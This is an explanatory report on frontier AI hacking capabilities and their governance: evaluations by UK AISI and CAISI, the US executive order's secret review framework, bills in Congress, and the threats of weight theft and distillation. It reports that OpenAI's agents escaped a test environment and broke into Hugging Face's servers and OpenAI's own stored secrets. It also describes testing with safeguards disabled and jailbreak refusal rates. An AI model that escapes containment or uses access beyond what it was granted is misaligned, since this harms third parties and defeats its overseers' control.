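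UK AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for these runs, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

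A thief with the weights would avoid the filters and account checks, so the right way to judge the danger of theft is to test the model with its safeguards off. CAISI's capability tests do this only partly. They disable the filters around the American models but leave in place the refusals trained into the weights, which a thief could also remove.

### Progress measured in expert hours

Step counts from different ranges cannot be compared, because nobody knows how a step in one relates to a step in another. UK AISI therefore also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert.

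The calculation uses the short tasks and measures each task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It runs a model on the whole set and works out the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes of expert time.

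AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time, which gives a doubling time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d*. In November 2025 the institute put *d* at 8 months:

2^(12/8) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months:

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 2^2.55 ≈ 5.9

Over two years, task length multiplies by 8 at the slower rate and by about 34 at the faster rate. The revised estimate does not depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Figures from METR, a research non-profit that measures software engineering in a similar way, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

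Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. At a doubling every 4.7 months, a horizon of 16 minutes would take about 23 months to reach eight hours. By the spring of 2026, well under a year after Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat behind the best hacking models of its day, so the comparison slightly exaggerates the jump. It was unclear at the time whether this was a single leap or the start of a steeper trend, and the short tasks can no longer settle the question.

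These tests can become saturated, meaning that once a model solves nearly everything in a test, its score stops rising however much the model improves. The institute kept its measure usable by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple set of tools, which deliberately lowers their scores. Without the token limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. ExploitBench became saturated even faster. The best score in CAISI's July report was 57%, and within months GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Zero Energy was saturated the first time it was used.

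An official should be wary of any single number from these measures, because the same model can appear far more capable with a large budget and a well-built framework such as ARTEX than with a small budget and simple tools. The direction and rough speed of change are more reliable, because the evaluators held the conditions steady from one model to the next.

### How far behind the open models are

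A stolen model's value depends on its lead over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Two Chinese models released in the summer of 2026 show how evaluators measure that lead.

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight hacking model at the time and placed it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. It scored 39% on a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag problems. The order of the leading models depended on the skill tested, since GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the capture-the-flag problems, 71% to 66%.

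GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that did not state one. This is consistent with what the FBI observed of the Chinese models behind ARTEX.

In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the best American models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, it scored 32% but achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

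But Kimi K3 completed the whole corporate attack in one of its ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Its lag in reliability was longer, and it had not caught up at all in the ability to take over a target through a flaw in V8. The assessment was also preliminary. CAISI normally combines many benchmarks on one scale, where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, for example from 1 in 11 to an even chance. Kimi K3's place on that scale is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

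UK AISI puts the general lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The lower figure comes from the short tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, and the upper figure comes from the ranges, where it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The institute treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. The lag can also exceed seven months. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading hacking model itself.

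None of these comparisons covers the models of late 2026. The institute matched GLM-5.2 with closed models that predate the jump that came with Mythos Preview, and it warns that open models may not repeat that jump on the same schedule. The published Zero Energy results include no open-weight models.

### What guarding closed weights is worth

If the lag holds, a developer that keeps its weights secret denies attackers a given level of ability for about 4 to 7 months after release. During that time, defenders with access to the closed model can look for and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers get an equivalent without safeguards. But a pump controller stays in service much longer than that, and good security at one company cannot extend the delay, because another company may publish a similar model.

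The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the leader handles tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those a model 4 to 7 months behind can handle. If the frontier speeds up and the lag doesn't change, that ratio rises, and so does the value of a stolen copy.

The estimate covers the time from one public release to the next. An unreleased model is the one most worth guarding, because a thief who copies a checkpoint during training extends their lead over everyone else by the weeks or months the developer spends on post-training and testing.

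Many attackers will not care. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September and blames freely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The weaknesses these attackers exploit are not new. Cheaper models also let attackers try more often. The 100-million-token run that cost $85 with Opus 4.6 cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. The cheap model may well be the better choice for someone searching the internet for badly protected utilities.

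Keeping weights closed therefore matters most for abilities that open models have not yet shown, such as finding a route through a well-built network or reliably using a browser flaw to take control of a machine. The attackers most likely to need these abilities are states that want to attack hardened targets, and developers also find it hardest to stop these states from stealing the weights.

### From a score to a power grid

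An official advising on the risk to a regional grid can draw a fairly strong conclusion about office networks from the Zero Energy results. Without its safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a small, carefully designed office network when it starts with a foothold and nobody is watching, and a typical run costs a few hundred dollars at most. It succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts its true success rate on that network above roughly 74% with 95% confidence. If a power company's offices are no better defended than Zero Energy, the official should assume that such a model could take them over too. The comparison is imperfect because Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A larger network could be easier or harder to take over, since it offers more ways in but is harder to navigate.

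The same results cannot support a statement about breakers and turbines, because Zero Energy contains none. The best evidence on machinery is that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, which overturned the belief that models could not complete an industrial attack at all. But Cooling Tower is one simulated system with a planned seven-step attack, while a real grid has many sites with different equipment, and operators who can take over by hand. Keeping a region dark would also take much more than opening one breaker. An official can say that the control network is no longer out of reach for AI working alone, but cannot predict a blackout from this evidence.

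Developers' own labels don't always show whether a model can attack infrastructure. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its scale. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can develop zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. UK AISI's results support the rating on the second criterion, which a model can meet without ever having sent a command to a power plant.

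Officials also have to forecast attacks, and so far models have scored highly on tests before recorded attacks have risen. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that British officials warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents at the start of November, while acknowledging that they had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later the NCSC reported its marked rise. The high scores had come at least half a year earlier, and the attacks that followed mostly used cheaper models and old weaknesses. NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That is a judgement about attackers' intentions as well as models' abilities, and no cyber range can test intentions.

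Better tests of the second are possible. UK AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. Idaho National Laboratory's *Controls Laboratory* connects imitation corporate networks to real control hardware that produces physical effects. NATO's 2026 Locked Shields exercise used a working power generation system, which 16 teams had to defend against a live attack, according to Computer Weekly. Putting a frontier model on the attacking side of such an exercise would answer many of the questions that Cooling Tower leaves open. The exercise would need careful isolation, because models from four developers reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

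Until then, an official learns more from pairing a model's score with facts about the grid: whether any control screens can be reached from the internet, whether anyone monitors the network at night, and how long a patch takes to install. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the NCSC's response to Zero Energy as advice to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. A grid operator can start reducing exposure at once, but patching control equipment within hours is often impossible.

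## Government review of models before release

UK AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the Astra models with their safeguards off. No US federal law requires developers to give officials that kind of access before release. The US government relies instead on Executive Order 14409 and voluntary agreements with CAISI. In June 2026, it also used export law against one company.

### The text of the order

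Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn its model's results without seeing the benchmark.

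The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework based on the benchmark. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use their early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

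The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners. It sets no minimum time between that release and a public one, so a developer could follow the order and open its model to everyone a day after the partners get it, or six months after. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release instead, as *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) does.

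The order subjects whatever the developer shares to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. It leaves the details to negotiation, and the law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to study the terms before opting in. The order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked from a government office would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

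Section 3 ends with a clause that rules out reading it as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for blocking a release, but the clause does not remove any powers they have under other laws.

The benchmark in section 3 measures what a model can do, and the required protections apply to what the government receives. Nothing in the section concerns how well the developer guards its own weights, so a developer could complete the process without describing its security to anyone.

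The order also told the Treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, which AI companies and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily. If five companies scan the same database program with similar models, they may all report the same flaw and overwhelm the program's maintainers. The clearinghouse should divide up the scanning, confirm that flaws are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches. Ropes & Gray warns that a court could subpoena the flaw data that companies share, although a 2015 law on sharing security information may protect some of it.

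The NSA advises on the clearinghouse, and intelligence agencies sometimes prefer to keep a flaw for their own use rather than disclose it. The government has an established process for deciding which to do. Jordan Rae Kelly, who worked on cyber policy in the first Trump White House, said in CyberScoop's *Where’s the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* that this process is too slow now that models find flaws in seconds. The order does not specify how the clearinghouse should handle the conflict between keeping and disclosing flaws.

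### Export controls, then a secret framework

Within weeks of the signing, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forlini reports that this effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with officials to strengthen their security. The office of Rep. Lieu, a Democrat who wants to require a shutdown capability in AI systems, says the Commerce Department "awkwardly" used an export law because it had nothing better suited.

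According to CyberScoop, the administration acted on private companies' threat reports, which described abilities that older commercial, open and Chinese models already had. If so, the controls took little away from attackers. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, doubted that a delay of months justified the burden on defenders who obey the law. Kelly saw merit in the administration's position but agreed that it had not been clear.

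Other developers gave the government early access that summer, before the framework was ready. Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. It is unclear how far the companies cooperated out of conviction and how far because they had seen what happened to Anthropic.

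According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August. On 4 August it went through the text with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, which reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and leaves out open models. The White House also reportedly agreed to a request from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference during development.

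The exclusion of open models seems odd, because developers can't recall weights after publishing them, which makes testing before release more important. One practical argument for the exclusion is that a voluntary American framework would not reach the Chinese developers whose open models attackers favour. But the exclusion also lets an American company publish a capable model's weights without this review.

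In September the White House obtained separate commitments from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that concentrates on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Under dates agreed with the administration on 3 December, the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord may bring more outside scrutiny than the August framework, but the two are separate. Because the White House withheld the framework, outsiders cannot easily tell whether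 it has changed since.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI had its own agreements with developers before the order. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before deployment (Nextgov/FCW, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, bringing the total to five developers.

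CAISI tests these models in classified settings, which presumably lets it use intelligence about how foreign hackers work. It also studies versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which are closer to what a thief would have than the American models in its published comparisons are.

The agreements cover national security risks in general, whereas the order's benchmark covers only hacking. CAISI is also part of a civilian standards agency, not an intelligence service, which matters to companies with foreign customers. Ropes & Gray points out that a developer based abroad may hesitate to submit a model to a US intelligence agency. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has called CAISI the right body for this work. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role in designing the benchmark and framework, and leaves unclear whether a CAISI test can replace the NSA's.

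### Project Glasswing

The best-known example of trusted-partner access is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, two months before the order. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software.

A review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This is a problem for a defensive programme, because a partner has to find a flaw before repairing it. Skill at exploitation still has some defensive use. Cato Networks, a security company in OpenAI's similar Trusted Access in Cyber programme, told CyberScoop that it uses OpenAI's models partly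 to decide which flaws to patch first, based on how easily an attacker could exploit them.

The partners' head start was short, especially for anyone with control equipment to patch. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use, and by July Kimi K3 had completed the British corporate range once.

Choosing partners therefore determines who can make repairs first. Ropes & Gray also expects commercial effects, since some companies will get the most capable models before their competitors. A rural water utility writes little of its own software, so it may gain more if its equipment supplier has access than if it has access itself. Each new partner also adds accounts that someone could steal, and criminals have already tried to reach an unreleased Claude model using other companies' keys.

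### One model, from first contact to release

The order's wording leaves much open, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an American company is training a closed model called Heron, and on 1 March a checkpoint completes the company's own simulated break-in for the first time.

The company can now ask the government whether Heron crosses the threshold. It would give the government test results, a description of the model and probably access to the checkpoint. It can also decline to ask, and because the threshold is secret, it might honestly believe that Heron is below it. In this case the company asks, the NSA runs the benchmark, and on 20 March the company learns that Heron is a covered frontier model. If Heron had scored lower, the process under the order would have ended there, although CAISI could still have tested Heron if the company had an agreement with it.

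The 30 days begin on 1 April, and this handover is the most delicate. The order mentions only "access", which could mean an account on the company's servers or a copy of the weights on a government machine. With an account, the weights stay on the company's servers, but the company might be able to see what the testers type, and the NSA will not want to expose classified questions. A copy of the weights would keep those questions private but give thieves a second target, outside the company's control. The company can refuse to hand over the weights, insist on conditions, offer ten days instead of 30 or withdraw.

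Late in April the testers report that Heron can reliably take over a common brand of firewall. The order gives the government no veto, so the company can add safeguards, postpone the release or carry on as planned. The company's lawyers would presumably mention Fable 5.

The company and the government also have to agree on partners. The company proposes three software makers, and the officials propose the firewall's manufacturer and a group of regional banks. The order calls for collaboration but doesn't specify who decides if the two sides disagree, so the company could probably reject a proposed partner. The partners get their accounts on 1 May and can report any flaws they find to the clearinghouse.

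On 15 June the company releases Heron to the public, without needing a permit. By then it has had three and a half months to train the model further, so the released version may not be the one the NSA tested. The difference could matter a great deal, as it did between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

### The argument over secrecy

Officials have good reasons to keep the questions secret. Campus Technology notes that a detailed public benchmark could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. A developer could also train its model on published questions, perhaps by accident, which would make the score meaningless. A report on how a model attacked a particular firewall would show others how to attack anyone who has not yet patched it.

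The review procedure does not need to be secret. UK AISI published success rates, running costs and even a mistake in its own setup for the Zero Energy hacking test, so a government can evidently disclose a lot about such tests. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for a public framework. They also asked it to explain, in an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary, how it would classify models, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal.

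Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Outsiders can't check whether the NSA holds rival companies to the same standard or has changed the threshold. A hospital that buys a reviewed model won't know what the review tested or what counted as a pass.

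Keeping the threshold secret also removes an early reason for developers to tighten their own defences. Ropes & Gray think developers may not be able to tell in advance whether a model will qualify. The case for hiding the questions seems strong, but it is much weaker for the rules and the right of appeal.

### How voluntary the review is

A voluntary scheme can start quickly. Officials wrote the framework in two months and had early access to several models before they finished it. Companies also tend to share more with a tester they have invited, and officials need the developers' engineers, who know how to get the best performance out of a model.

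A company with something to hide can opt out of a voluntary review. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups made this argument in a September letter to the Senate. They welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments as a step forward but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They called for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

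Critics also complain that the scheme is less voluntary than it looks. The government buys AI, funds research and controls exports, and Campus Technology points out that a company dependent on federal contracts may have little choice. Such a company would face something close to regulation, without the published criteria and procedural protections that normally come with it. A large developer can manage this with its lawyers and security staff, but a small one may not know that the framework applies to it. The senators added that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones.

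Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, writing that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This seems a little overstated, since the export controls on Anthropic's models are the only clear case of the government forcing a model off the market. But that one case may be enough to influence every other developer, and there was no published rule that a developer could have followed to avoid it.

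### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace this arrangement with law. Three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test | Conditions for release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Put forward by Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
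| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced its introduction on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with a power to block release | Discussion draft released on 2 December |

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the first version on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts their developers by size and defines "very large" developers as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Verification organisations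 licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether these companies kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An attack that blacked out a region could qualify, but a string of small attacks on rural utilities might not, because no single attack would reach either threshold. Risk is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, which leaves the verifiers very broad discretion.

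The newsletter Policy Gradients explains that the July bill would have let the Commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. ARI objected that in other cases developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. It also warned that the bill would override state laws at once, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte saw having uniform national rules, instead of different rules in fifty states, as one of the bill's main advantages. Hashim and colleagues report that neither the revised version nor the other two bills would override stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

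The MONITOR Act, whose announcement Targeted News Service carried, would affect Heron mainly at release, because the company would need approval to release the model on 15 June. The SAFE AI Act would affect Heron from the beginning. Government evaluators would already be working inside the company and would test Heron before the company's staff could deploy it internally. Internal use can also be dangerous. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Lieu's office says the model responsible had escaped from a test environment.

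The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, proposes civil penalties and emergency powers. The proposal is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The draft, which Targeted News Service reported on 2 December, is not yet a formal bill.

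Hashim thinks the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is time. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate held for 18 months, models would by then handle tasks about 14 times as long as they could when the law passed.

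None of the three is law, and little time remains to pass them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

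## How a model can be stolen, copied or tampered with

The company training Heron, the hypothetical model, has to plan its defences long before the NSA or anyone else tests what Heron can do. Security teams usually begin with a threat model, a list of what is worth attacking, who might attack it and how they could reach it. Someone could steal Heron's weights, a rival could copy some of its abilities from its answers alone, or an attacker could alter the data, code or weights so that Heron no longer behaves as its developer intended.

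### Five classes of attacker

RAND based its 2024 study of model weight security on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study sorts attacks into five classes, called operational capacities (OC), according to the attacker's resources.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | No tools or access prepared in advance | Hobbyists |
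| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications | Many state hacking groups |
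| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. Even the most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations, but RAND thinks they can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. A leading AI company can hardly assume that it is too low a priority to be the target of one.

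RAND's OC3 category covers both a gang of ten professionals and a single unhappy employee. RAND groups them because stopping either takes about the same investment, although the security measures needed are only partly the same.

RAND defined these classes by human labour and money in 2024, and AI has since changed what an attacker can do with a given amount of either. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra against the Zero Energy network cost $168, so an OC1 budget would pay for almost six. Those runs used a model without its cyber safeguards and began with a foothold in the network, which an amateur would not normally have. Still, a developer that pictures OC1 as a hobbyist with a free weekend may underestimate what such an attacker can now do.

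### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to a model's weights, in nine categories. Four cover attacks on the digital controls around the weights: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining the access system and bypassing it. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, access to hard-to-reach data or networks, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or manipulation of people (human intelligence). Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes somewhere.

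Experts rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each route in one operation against an average technology company with basic security. Eight routes were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A developer that wants to stop only criminals can therefore ignore those eight, but one that worries about states has to deal with all 38. Attackers usually combine several routes in one operation.

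Stolen credentials are probably the easiest way to start. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to score the routes for stealing research methods, the experts rated exposed credentials, badly configured systems and social engineering (tricking people into giving access) as feasible even for OC1 attackers. These routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. If the stolen account can't read the weights, the intruder has to move from it to one that can.

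A training run also creates many copies of the model that an attacker could steal. The cluster saves checkpoints throughout the run, and an engineer might copy one to a less protected machine for a quick test. Security on the main store does not protect that copy, and RAND counts extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack route.

Many attackers can also get in through a software flaw that the victim has failed to patch, and some can find an occasional zero-day. In 2024, RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible it was for different attackers to have many zero-days. GPT-6 Astra has since found several in testing, so the ability to find them may now be spreading to less well-funded attackers.

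Attackers can also go through a supplier, as the ARTEX users did with ConnectWise. Most AI development depends on open-source software, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts gave attacks through such software high scores for every class of attacker. Tampering with hardware is much harder because it takes physical access, contacts in manufacturing or a long-term presence that most amateurs lack. If the Heron company rents its cluster, the cloud host's administrators, whom the company did not hire, have some of the same power as its own staff. A government tester or trusted partner that holds a copy of the weights is also a potential risk.

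Physical routes range from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover of the building. Small devices are the more likely problem. RAND gives the example of a $180 USB cable that provides full remote control of a machine. Attackers with large budgets can also read secrets from the signals that electronic equipment leaks, though RAND's experts differed widely on how practical this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

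The risk also depends on the country in which a developer operates. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret, and warns that developers will find it much harder to protect their models in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets at home. A developer that builds a data centre abroad for cheap electricity may be taking on this risk.

### Insiders and spies

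The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. An employee may act alone, take a bribe or give in to threats, and a state can place its own candidate in a job. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that people using false identities had already sought jobs there. Anthropic also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

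In October 2026 an OpenAI engineer was arrested and charged with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). OpenAI dismissed the engineer. The charge is unproven. Leavy (2026), in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*, describes the alleged device as a $14 circuit board, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a room that executives used. Researchers quoted by DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, saw the case as a reason to limit what employees can access.

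A microphone can pick up a research method, but not several terabytes of model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes for stealing methods, six of them new, including conversations designed to draw out secrets and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Their experts worried most about human intelligence, or spying through people. Some of these leaks involve no spy, because researchers discuss their work in conference talks and at parties.

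AI agents can also act as insiders, so an outsider who could steer one would not need to recruit an employee. OpenAI blamed its own models for the July break-in at Hugging Face, which it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets.

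### Copying through answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely use this method to make small, cheap versions of their own models. When a competitor does it against the owner's terms, protecting the weights file does not help, because the competitor needs only the model's answers. The copy also lacks the original's account checks and filters.

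On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models without permission. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies wrote that the companies had used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They believe the Chinese government probably knew.

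The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used resellers called "transfer stations", which hide a customer's location, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. They particularly wanted chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, because these show how to solve a problem as well as the solution. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product.

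Billions of tokens is little compared with the data used for pre-training, which came to 260 billion tokens even for a 13-billion-parameter research model. The copied answers would be more useful in post-training, and the agencies mention fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This may explain how Moonshot could have used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 in Kimi K3, which came out only the month after Fable 5.

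The agencies' figures do not establish that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' work, as the agencies claim, because they include no estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it. The agencies also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These errors and oddities don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI have also made, but they are a reason to treat the model-by-model lists with caution.

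China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes its spokesperson, Mao Ning, who credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The ministry urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the news agency's questions.

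Distillation also seems to give a rival less than theft would. Kimi K3 still fell well short of the strongest American models in the British and American hacking tests, whereas a thief with the weights of one of those models would have had its full ability at once. The gap could narrow if reasoning traces become easier to collect. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which could have made distillation cheaper.

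### Poisoned data and altered code

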